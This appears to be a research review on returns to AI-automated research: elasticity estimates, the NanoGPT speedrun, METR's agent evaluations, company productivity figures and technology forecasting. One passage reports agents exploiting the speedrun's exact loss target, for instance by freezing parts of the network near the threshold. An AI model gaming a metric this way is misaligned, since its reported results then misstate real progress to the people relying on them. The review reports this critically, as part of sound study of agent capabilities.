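When σ is below 1, effort can never exceed a fixed multiple of the available compute, here 2. When σ is above 1, labour can eventually do almost all the work. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive when progress would accelerate without limit if AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When σ is above 1, this happens if λ exceeds β. When σ equals 1, it happens if λ(1 − ε) exceeds β. When σ is below 1, it happens only if β is negative, and in that case human researchers could produce the same acceleration without AI.

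This last result assumes that better algorithms do not reduce the compute needed for useful experiments. If they did, both inputs would grow in step with A, and the condition would return to λ greater than β for any value of σ.

### What AI companies' choices reveal about σ

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four companies responded to changing prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The size of the response is σ:

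$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{c} + \text{constant}$$

where w is the wage and c is the price of compute. If the relative price of compute halves and compute per employee doubles, σ is 1. If compute per employee quadruples, σ is 2.

The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Wages come from DeepMind's accounts up to 2023 and from OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018; the researchers filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They based the price of compute on rental rates for the chips each company probably had at the time, converted into calculations per dollar. Headcounts include staff who do no research.

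The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year. They base this ratio on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

They then estimated σ in two ways. The first uses experiment compute as the input, regardless of the size of the experiments. The second uses the number of experiments that the compute could run at nearly the size of the company's largest models, since ideas that work in small models may fail in large ones. Standard errors are in brackets.

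| Sample or method | σ, total experiment compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

When Whitfill and Wu also allow for errors in the underlying data, the standard errors of the main estimates rise to 0.66 and 0.42. σ can't be negative in the model, but the second estimate, −0.10, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first estimate implies that labour replaces compute easily, while the second implies that it can't replace experiments at all.

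The same history can support both conclusions. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute halves and a company quadruples its compute per employee. The first method gives a σ of 2. Now suppose the company's largest models also grew eightfold. An experiment at that scale needs eight times the compute at half the price, so it costs four times as much, and the company can run only half as many per employee. Use has halved in response to a fourfold rise in price, which gives a σ of 0.5. Although compute became cheaper over these years, frontier experiments became more expensive, and companies kept spending more on them.

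Whitfill and Wu see merits in both versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate, and in fact the estimate changes drastically. The first result is also fragile. A different calculation of compute prices lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, although they describe the checks as qualitatively similar.

The second result is less stable than it looks. Because research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Once the regression controls for training compute, the remaining variation in the compute-to-labour ratio comes only from the number of employees. An estimate near zero therefore means that headcount did not respond to relative prices among company-years with similar training compute. This is compatible with σ being close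 to zero, but we would also expect it if companies hired as fast as they could find people and gave little weight to the price of chips.

Both estimates treat all labour as alike. During these years companies could hire more researchers, but not ones who thought 30 times as fast, so the data cannot show whether such researchers would need fewer experiments.

### Asking researchers about life with less compute

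Ryan Greenblatt used some poll questions and his own guesses to estimate that researchers who improve AI capabilities would work about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, after they had adapted to the shortage. Since $10^{0.4}$ is about 2.5, he used a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of 0.4 on compute and the remaining 0.6 on labour.

Greenblatt measures an increase in labour by how much faster the existing staff would have to work to get as much done. He thought the research workforce, adjusted for declining quality, doubled every year. He converts this into a 1.6-fold increase in speed by raising 2 to the power of 0.7, a crowding penalty from an earlier model by Davidson. With compute fixed, the exponent on headcount is 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42, somewhat higher than the 0.31 implied by Davidson and Houlden's median.

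His next step went wrong. He multiplied the yearly growth factors of compute (4) and labour (1.6), each raised to its exponent, and got 2.3. Algorithms had improved about 3.5-fold a year, so he multiplied the result by a constant of 1.52 to match. With that constant, doubling labour appeared to multiply progress by 1.52 × $2^{0.6}$, or 2.3. Because this was more than 2, he concluded that AI research could probably accelerate itself.

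A commenter noticed that the constant depends on the length of the period. With half-yearly growth factors, which are the square roots of the yearly ones, the constant is 1.23 and the result is 1.9, which is less than 2 and reverses the conclusion. The correct calculation divides growth rates, which do not have this problem:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r = 0.6 \times \frac{\ln 3.5}{0.4\ln 4 + 0.6\ln 1.6} \approx 0.9$$

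Greenblatt accepted the correction. The threshold for acceleration is now 1, and 0.9 falls just short of it. If the answer to the poll question had been 3 times slower instead of 2.5, the result would be 0.72. He also came to think that a doubling of training efficiency might be worth about two doublings of research labour, which would raise 0.9 to 1.8. The result depends so much on a few guesses that it doesn't establish which side of the threshold AI research is on.

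The Cobb-Douglas assumption matters even more for large changes. The poll asked about less compute, and the answer is compatible with very different outcomes for more labour. If σ were 0.5 instead of 1, a weight of one sixth on compute would give the same 2.5-fold slowdown, but unlimited labour could make research at most 6 times as fast. With the Cobb-Douglas function, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research 63 times as fast.

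### Weighting inputs by what companies spend

Budgets give another estimate of ε. Suppose a company spends 60 per cent of its research budget on compute and 40 per cent on people. Adding 1 per cent more compute then costs 1.5 times as much as adding 1 per cent more labour. If the extra compute brought less than 1.5 times as much progress as the extra labour, the company should move money from compute to people, and if it brought more, the company should do the reverse. If the company has already found the best mix, and doubling both inputs doubles research effort, the weights must therefore be 0.6 for compute and 0.4 for labour.

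This reasoning holds for small changes whatever the value of σ. It is of little use for a thousandfold increase in labour, because the weights stay constant only in the Cobb-Douglas case. Even for small changes, spending understates the value of compute if companies cannot buy as many chips as they want.

The choice of budget greatly affects how much extra labour is needed to speed up research. MacAskill and Moorhouse use US statistics for research of all kinds, in which labour accounts for about 70 per cent of spending. With their λ of 0.75, making progress ten times as fast through cognitive labour alone requires 80 times as much labour, compared with 22 times if research needed no physical inputs. With the labour weight of one third that Ho and Whitfill chose for AI research, the same speed-up requires 10,000 times as much labour.

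Even one third may be too high. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI in 2024, $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, leave out a separate category, training. The one-to-three ratio that Whitfill and Wu cite implies that training cost about $3 billion. But Epoch AI estimates that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year did not go into final training runs. Much of the spending classed as training presumably went to experiments, trial runs and models that the company never released.

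If 90 per cent of the combined $4 billion counts as experiment compute, compute makes up 84 per cent of research spending and labour 16 per cent. Recalculating Ho and Whitfill's result for OpenAI with these weights lowers (1 − ε)r from 0.32 to about 0.15. Some of that compute probably generated training data or served other purposes, so 84 per cent may be too high. The 40 per cent that Greenblatt took from his poll is still much lower, possibly because researchers can adapt to a shortage of chips better than their employers' budgets suggest.

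If experiment compute had always been nine times the compute for final runs, instead of a third of it, only the constant in Whitfill and Wu's regressions would change. If that ratio rose over time, however, both of their estimates would change, and one year of accounts from one company is not enough to rule that out.

The 90 per cent figure also means that a company could gain little experiment compute by reallocating the compute it already has. If OpenAI had cancelled every final training run in 2024 and given the chips to its researchers, they would have had only 11 per cent more compute for experiments.

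## Observed returns inside AI companies and on single research tasks

A company's accounts mix hundreds of projects, and outsiders cannot tell which ones produced the progress. On a single well-defined task, an observer can measure the hours people put in and the improvement they got. The best-documented example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

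### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its loss on a fixed collection of web text falls to 3.28. They all use eight Nvidia H100 chips but can change almost everything else, including the network design, the optimiser and the low-level code that runs on the chips. Since the hardware and the target stay the same, halving the training time counts as doubling A.

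Training in the NanoGPT speedrun took 45 minutes in May 2024 and about 3 minutes by January 2025. The record then stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025 and fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. By March 2026 it was 1.43 minutes, after 77 records from 36 contributors (METR, April 2026). The only later figure comes from a social-media post by Wang (2026), who credited an AI system from a group called Recursive with cutting the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June.

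A rose 15-fold in the first eight months and only about twofold in the next fourteen. This slowdown is weaker evidence of diminishing returns than it appears, because much of the early progress came from work that other people had already done. METR sorted the records by the origin of the idea. Techniques imported from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work 3.0 times, and new inventions 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records was a new invention, compared with a third of the later records. That early invention was Muon, an optimiser that developers have since used in much larger models such as Kimi K2.

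In a second study, METR (July 2026) estimated how many hours people spent on the records. Two prolific contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8 per cent improvement, or about 14 hours for each 1 per cent. For the other records, METR had a language model estimate the hours from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates were 37 per cent below the contributors' own, so METR scaled them up. The total was about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000 at $150 an hour.

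| Stretch of the contest | Cost of human effort | Cost of a 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to record 19 (January 2025) | $50,000 | $200 |
| Records 19 to 82 (to April 2026) | $200,000 | $2,500 |

If we treat the whole contest as one process, the effort needed for a 1 per cent improvement rose 12.5-fold while A rose about 5.6-fold between the midpoints of the two stretches, which implies a β of roughly 1.5. Within the second stretch, however, METR found that the effort per 1 per cent did not rise as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which doubled A, so β is about 0. The origin of the ideas explains most of the gap between these two values, because an invented change took about eight times as much effort per 1 per cent as an imported one.

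METR doubts that a β of zero would hold over a wider range, and it may not hold even within this one. The two contributors said that good ideas became scarcer while their own tools and intuition improved, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out. In the Jones equation, θ would then have risen as difficulty grew, keeping the effort per improvement constant even though β was positive. The estimates of hours are also uncertain. One contributor reported about 500 hours of background thinking and conversation that the total leaves out, and for one record the language model estimated 7 hours while the contributor remembered 40.

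### Where AI agents fall behind people

METR then used the human cost to evaluate AI agents, which plan and run experiments without a person's help. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as people would with the same money. The agent is better value than people only below that budget.

Agents built on six different models started from record 78, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each had five days, 32 chips and up to $10,000 to spend on computing and on running the model. Training times vary from run to run, so METR later did at least 40 new runs of every solution that an agent had reported as an improvement. The apparent gains of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared. Newer models gained roughly the same amount from each doubling of their spending, so the gain from one more dollar roughly halved every time total spending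 doubled.

| Model | Confirmed improvement | Horizon if 1% costs people $2,500 | Horizon at $1,000 | Horizon at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 | $120 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 | $160 | $9,400 |

At the main estimate of human costs, $10,000 would buy a 4 per cent improvement from people, well over twice what the best agent found. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the agents, because experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, while METR counted only labour on the human side, as contributors had spent little on computing. But cheaper experiments would not raise the horizon much. A 1.5 per cent improvement from people would cost $3,750, so the horizon cannot exceed that figure unless the agent finds a larger improvement. The assumed human cost affects the horizon far more, as the last two columns show.

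The contest's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the two agents' ideas good enough to accept. Those ideas accounted for only 50 to 60 per cent of the speed-up. Some of the remaining changes exploited the exact loss target, for example by freezing part of the network when the loss was almost low enough. Much of the agents' effort went into small adjustments. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them combining the same few settings in different ways, and the maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

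AI agents had also helped set four official records by March 2026, each credited jointly to an agent and a person. *Aster* (2026), which describes one of the agents, reports improvements of 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6 per cent for three of the records. METR classed none of the four ideas behind the records as deep, but added that they were not very different from those in a random selection of recent human records. Nobody has published how many attempts failed or how closely people guided the agents.

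### The apple-picking model

An agent can beat people on a budget of $1,000 and lose to them at $10,000. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains this pattern by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of the apples, while an agent picks faster but can reach only the lower branches, so a company that runs the agent ten times does not get ten times the gain.

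Let h be the share of apples within the agent's reach. People find unpicked apples at a rate $c_P$ per dollar and agents at a rate $c_A$. After a company has spent $x_P$ on people and $x_A$ on agents, the share of apples left on the tree is

$$h\,e^{-c_P x_P - c_A x_A} + (1-h)\,e^{-c_P x_P}$$

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones. Suppose h is 0.2, a single agent run finds 90 per cent of the remaining low apples, and people, for the same money, find 18 per cent of all remaining apples.

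| Money spent | Picked by agents alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 2 units | 19.8% | 32.8% |
| 3 units | 20.0% | 44.9% |

The agent makes as much progress as people do with the first unit of spending, but further spending adds almost nothing. Running it twice does not double the progress because the second run searches branches that the first has nearly exhausted.

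A company that wants the most progress for its money should therefore use agents first and switch to people when the next dollar brings the same return from either. Cunningham and Shetty show that this happens at

$$x_A = \frac{1}{c_A}\ln\frac{h\,(c_A-c_P)}{(1-h)\,c_P}$$

If agents pick ten times as fast as people and h is 0.2, the company should switch to people once agents have taken 56 per cent of the apples they can reach. From then on, people make the same percentage progress per dollar as they would have without the agents. Each generation of agents produces a jump, followed by a return to the old pace, whereas standard models of automated research predict a lasting acceleration. But new AI models appear so often that a series of jumps could look like a smooth acceleration.

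The Jones equation cannot represent this pattern, because it describes the state of a field by the single number A. Two training programs could be equally efficient, but an agent might find far more easy improvements in one that only people had worked on than in one that agents had already searched. Estimates of r from decades of human research may therefore be a poor guide to the returns to spending on agents, which depend on how many easy improvements people have left behind.

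Some evidence supports this dependence on the starting point. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work on his own small training program, which he had tuned by hand, it tried about 700 changes in two days. Roughly 20 of them worked, and together they cut the training time by about 11 per cent. METR's best agent found far less, 1.5 per cent, in code that dozens of contributors and a few agents had already improved. In one passage, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in early 2026 could do about a week of professional work, and in another they put it at around a month. The $3,300 horizon from METR's later experiment corresponds to only 22 hours.

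The model fixes in advance which apples an agent can reach, so a human discovery never creates new work for agents. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, suggests that in practice human discoveries often do. Two agents competed on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Over about 10,000 training runs, they reduced the count to 2,930, against a human record of 2,990. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. They did best when they could combine and tune methods that people had recently published. In the final round, after human contestants had overtaken them, the agents adopted the new human methods and cut their counts from about 3,040 steps to 2,930 and 2,950.

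A shortage of ideas also appears outside the speedrun. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system whose agents do post-training research from start to finish for about $12,000 in chip time and model use. Once the agents could run experiments smoothly, the clearest remaining limit was the lack of diversity in their ideas.

Newer models seem to flatten out later. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models over 153 runs of the step-counting contest.

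| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |

Fable 5 cut the step count by another 9 per cent after the first day, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that runs out of improvements to find within a few hours. The comparison is loose, since these are the best results from runs of unequal length, and a lower step count doesn't guarantee a shorter training time. Still, METR's figures for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 probably understate what the best agents can now do.

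### What AI companies report

Most of the evidence from inside companies is about the work itself rather than the progress it produces. Cunningham and colleagues collect the main figures.

| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain reported by Anthropic staff, Claude Mythos Preview system card | about 4-fold | April 2026 |
| Productivity gain reported by technical workers, METR survey | 1.4- to 2-fold | May 2026 |
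| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | about 8-fold rise | 2024 to mid-2026 |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs internal coding agents | 100-fold rise | six months to July 2026 |

They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. People are poor judges of how fast they would have worked without a tool, and a METR study in 2025 found that AI assistance slowed experienced programmers down. It is clearer that the gain has grown than how large it is. When Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, estimates of how much AI helped engineers varied and were not conclusively above zero. Even if the fourfold gain were accurate, it would amount to 9 per cent more research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than the 15 per cent needed for self-sustaining acceleration in Cunningham and colleagues' model.

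Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", and put the share at 26 per cent for August 2026. But in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, the company reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

These figures are easier to reconcile than they look because, with compute fixed, multiplying research labour raises the pace of progress by a much smaller factor. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate, for example, implies an exponent of about 0.31 on labour. The table applies that exponent to the reported figures, treating each as a true increase in research labour.

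| Assumed increase in research labour | Resulting pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (low end of METR's survey) | 1.11 times as fast |
| 2-fold (high end of METR's survey) | 1.24 times |
| 4-fold (Anthropic's staff) | 1.5 times |
| 8-fold (lines of code) | 1.9 times |

None of them would double the pace, which would take a ninefold increase in research labour. The share of work that Claude leads implies an even smaller speedup. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work with no human help and staff spent the time they saved on the rest, research labour would rise by 35 per cent and the pace by about 10 per cent. The absence of a doubling is therefore compatible with both large and small productivity gains, so we cannot use it to judge whether Anthropic's staff were exaggerating.

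### Why more code need not mean more progress

Software development outside the AI companies shows a similar gap between activity and results. In a field study published in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Such a gap can have three causes, with different implications for AI research.

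One possible explanation for releases rising less than coding speed is a bottleneck. Writing code is only part of producing a release, and the other parts, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works, may take as long as before. If coding used to take 36 per cent of the time and is now 2.8 times as fast, releases rise by about 30 per cent. Even instantaneous coding would raise them by only 56 per cent unless the other parts also sped up.

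Diminishing returns are another possible explanation. Developers probably make the most valuable changes first, so the additional code goes into features that matter less. The extra activity may also be partly an artefact of measurement, because an agent can write 200 lines where a person would have written 50, or split one change into several.

Researchers can tell these causes apart by seeing what happens when the other inputs increase. If the cause is a bottleneck, adding testers and reviewers would relieve it and output would jump. If it is diminishing returns, each further increase in all the inputs would still add less output than the last. If the extra code was never worth anything, adding reviewers would make no difference, and a better measure would show that productivity had not risen.

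The speedrun contains examples of all three. Repeated runs showed that the gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were measurement error. The later gains of Opus 4.8 were real but diminishing. When Prime Intellect's agents ran short of ideas, new human methods restarted their progress, as one would expect if ideas were the bottleneck. The agents' flattening curve alone would not have been enough to distinguish the last two cases.

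Confusing a bottleneck with diminishing returns leads to bad forecasts. Bottlenecks can disappear quickly once AI systems learn to do the remaining tasks, whereas the difficulty represented by β keeps growing with A. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, accordingly treats the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of bottlenecks as separate determinants of progress. (He is not the Jones of the Jones equation.)

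A bottleneck can also lie in the software that researchers are trying to improve. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two components whose computing costs add up:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Suppose each component uses half the compute and AI can improve only the second. Making the second component ten times as efficient raises A by 82 per cent, but however much that component improves, A can at most double. Progress would come in a spurt that ends once the first component uses most of the compute. They expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as in making models run faster, and least in designing new architectures. Speedrun results are very cheap to check, so agents may do better there than in research on the largest models, where a single test can cost millions of dollars.

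### Experiments that could measure the returns directly

Past data cannot separate λ from the weights on labour and compute, since companies increased everything at once. An experiment could change one input at a time. If labour and compute combine as in the Cobb-Douglas function, the pace of progress should change by the following factors:

- Twice the researchers with the same compute: $2^{\lambda(1-\varepsilon)}$
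- Twice the compute with the same researchers: $2^{\lambda\varepsilon}$
- Twice as much of both: $2^{\lambda}$

The third factor gives λ, and comparing it with the first gives ε. The three results also test the Cobb-Douglas assumption, under which the product of the first two factors should equal the third. If doubling both inputs gives a larger factor than that product, labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than Cobb-Douglas implies, and σ is below 1.

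Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. Random allocation matters because managers normally give more resources to the projects they consider promising. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, five people cost about $375,000 for three months, so 20 teams would cost $7.5 million before compute. Even 20 teams might not give a precise answer, because progress tends to come in occasional large steps. In a 2025 article, Ho and Whitfill proposed a simpler variant that randomises only individual researchers' compute budgets. This would measure the effect of compute, λε, but not λ.

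AI agents could take the place of the staff. An experimenter can run identical agents many times from the same starting point, which no one can do with people. Testing three sizes of agent team with three compute budgets, ten times each, would take 90 runs and cost about $900,000 if the average cost matched the $10,000 that METR spent per run. The results would apply to AI labour on a small task. If Cunningham and Shetty are right, the results would also depend on how much agents had already improved the code, and would go out of date with each new model.

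The quickest method is to spend a few minutes asking each research manager how much more progress they would make in each of the three cases above. Suppose their answers are 1.2, 1.4 and 1.68 times the current pace. Since 1.2 × 1.4 is 1.68, the answers fit the Cobb-Douglas function, with a λ of 0.75 and an ε of about 0.65. Such answers are guesses about situations that few managers have experienced, and they could be as inflated as the staff's estimates of their own productivity.

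A company could measure how much research productivity rises with each step in model capability by giving a newer model to a random half of its researchers for a few months while the rest keep the old one. Cunningham and colleagues regard this gain as the hardest part of the feedback loop to estimate. The main drawback would be that the researchers with the old model get less done. METR considers experiments that compare people with and without AI help very informative but difficult to organise.

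Ho and Whitfill also want tests of whether methods developed in small training runs still work in large ones, which would show how far researchers can get without more compute. A conclusive test needs a training run at the scale of the best current models, so only a few companies could afford it.

Short experiments of this kind cannot measure β, because A hardly changes while they last. An alternative is to apply equal effort to different starting points, such as an early and a late version of the same training program, and compare the percentage gains. However, agents may already know how the early version was later improved. When METR started agents from a November 2024 speedrun record, one said it would apply "known speedrun improvements", which it had evidently learned about in training. People who know the contest would have the same advantage. A fair comparison would need a program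 whose later versions were never public, and AI companies have many of those.

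## What smooth progress trends can and cannot tell a forecaster

Until someone runs such experiments, forecasters have to rely mainly on trend lines. Researchers have tested how well this works by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from only the data available at a past date and comparing them with what happened.

### The record of extrapolation

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested how well six formulas would have predicted the past costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, using 10 to 39 years of data for each. The two most accurate were Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage whenever cumulative production doubles, and a general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. A formula that combined the two fitted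 the data it was given well but predicted later costs poorly.

Errors grew steadily as forecasts looked further ahead. The team used solar data up to 2009 to forecast a price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of about a factor of two in either direction. They forecast 2 cents for 2030, with an expected error of more than a factor of five.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why errors grow in this way. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. If a forecaster estimates the average from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

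$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

in units of the squared yearly scatter. The τ comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the average rate, which matters more the further ahead one looks. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate the scatter as well.

| Years ahead | Typical error with m = 5 | Typical error with m = 16 |
|---|---|---|
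| 1 | 1.5 times the yearly scatter | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 4.5 times | 2.8 times |
| 10 | 7.7 times | 4.3 times |
| 20 | 14 times | 7.2 times |

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, using m = 5. The errors grew with τ as expected, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Longer histories improved the forecasts, which suggests that the underlying rates were fairly stable. The forecasts had no clear bias up to 11 years ahead, but over longer spans progress was slightly slower than forecast.

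This record somewhat overstates how reliable such forecasts are, because the researchers began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster doesn't know in advance which technologies those will be. Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a test on six energy technologies in which every method, including expert judgement, tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

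Technologies that improve faster are also harder to forecast. The cost of milk fell by 2 per cent a year with a scatter of about 2 per cent, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell by 57 per cent a year with a typical yearly scatter of a factor of 2.3. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line relating scatter to the rate of improvement across all the technologies. On that line, a technology that improves threefold a year, the familiar estimate for algorithmic efficiency, would have a yearly scatter of about a factor of 2.4. With ten years of data, a forecast of 27-fold progress over three years would have a typical error of a factor of 7 either way. This is a rough guide at best, because only DNA sequencing comes close to that speed in their data.

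### Sudden jumps

Average errors are a poor guide to rare breaks in a trend. The research group AI Impacts searched for such breaks in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last updated substantially in 2020. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then stood 200 units higher five years later, that rise would have taken 100 years at the previous rate, so the jump would be 95 years.

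| Type of jump | Number of jumps | Trends affected, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| More than 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| More than 10 years and clearly off the trend | 20 | 16 |
| More than 100 years and clearly off the trend | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. AI Impacts drew its cases from around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, so the frequencies are a loose upper bound for technology in general. Even in this sample, large clear jumps accounted for only 14 per cent of a trend's total progress on average.

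Neither of the two AI trends jumped more than ten years ahead of its earlier pace. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a rating four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of trend, though that trend was based on just two years of competition results.

A threshold of ten years is very high for a field that moves as fast as AI. If A triples every year, ten years of progress is a 59,000-fold improvement. An overnight thousandfold gain would transform the field, but it would equal just over six years of progress at that rate, so it would not appear in the table.

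The size of a jump also depends on the trend one expected. Naval ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the SS Great Eastern, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend. It would have been about 400 years ahead if ship sizes had been growing exponentially.

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) noticed that jumps often mark the start of a faster trend. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace presents this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards, not a return to the old trend.

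Some jumps were also foreseeable from a different trend. The record time for crossing the Atlantic fell suddenly in 1919. Aircraft had been improving gradually for years, but they could not compete for the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. A forecaster who followed the speed and range of aircraft could have predicted the jump.

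### Why progress usually looks smooth

If a field averages N independent advances of similar size each year, its yearly total typically varies by a fraction 1/√N, or 50 per cent with four advances and 10 per cent with a hundred. Broad measures should therefore be smoother than narrow ones, because they combine more advances. Grace expects the top speed of Volkswagens to be jumpier than that of all cars, but is not sure the rule holds, because a steady narrow trend can abruptly change the slope of a broad one by overtaking it, as aircraft did.

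A single large invention can also take effect gradually over many years. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, for instance, the Transformer's advantage grew with compute.

The inputs usually grew smoothly too. In almost every case Nagy and colleagues examined, production rose roughly exponentially. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found a similar pattern in AI over several decades. Computing resources doubled about every two years, while papers and patents doubled about every ten. They explain the difference with a Cobb-Douglas function that gives computing a weight of 0.2, which they took from the payroll share of research organisations instead of fitting it to the AI data. With that weight, doubling computing every two years would by itself double output every ten.

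The same model fits the "AI winters", the periods of reduced funding in the 1970s and from the late 1980s, without treating them as exceptions. It fits recent benchmarks less well, because they doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI's share of all computing rose, which their data do not capture. Papers and patents measure research activity more than progress, so the smoothness of those series is weak evidence about A.

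Even irregular effort would leave only faint marks on a trend, because A depends on all the effort that went before. Take λ = β = 0.5, with A and effort both tripling every year, and suppose a company doubles its effort for three months before returning to its old plan. The accumulated form of the Jones equation gives the result:

1. Research adds to the stock $A^{0.5}$ at a rate proportional to $E^{0.5}$. Doubling effort therefore raises additions by a factor of √2, or 41 per cent.
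2. Without the extra effort, the stock would rise from 1 to $3^{0.125}$, or 1.147, in three months. With it, the stock reaches 1 + 1.414 × 0.147, or 1.208.
3. The stock is then 5.3 per cent above its old path. Squaring gives A, which is 10.9 per cent above its old path.
4. At the normal pace, A grows by 10.9 per cent in about 1.1 months.

So three months of doubled effort put the company only 1.1 months ahead. A year later, the lead has shrunk to about 0.7 months, because the extra contribution is fixed while the stock keeps growing.

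No existing measure of capability would reliably detect a lead of 1.1 months. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a lead of that size amounts to about 1.3 points. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for one leading model, GPT-5.5 Pro, is about 6 points wide. A smooth capability trend is therefore only weak evidence that research effort changed smoothly, and it gives no reason to think that effort doesn't matter.

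### Forecasting from inputs instead of dates

Moore's law predicts cost from time, while Wright's law predicts it from cumulative production, a stand-in for effort. Nagy and colleagues use an observation by the economist Sahal to explain why the two laws perform almost equally well. If cost falls at a constant rate a and cumulative production grows at a constant rate p, then cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −a/p, so both laws fit the same history equally well. The later study *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecast errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases.

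Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. Solar panels became about 10 per cent cheaper a year while production doubled roughly every three years, so costs fell by 26 per cent with each doubling. If production began to double every 18 months, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by about 18 per cent a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10 per cent. Nagy and colleagues could not test which law is right, because their database has too few cases in which production departed from exponential growth.

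The ratio a/p plays the same role in Wright's law as r does in the Jones equation. A forecaster who has estimated r from steady growth can multiply it by the expected growth rate of effort to find the long-run growth rate of A, without knowing λ. Extending the past trend in A over time gives the same answer as long as effort keeps growing at its old rate.

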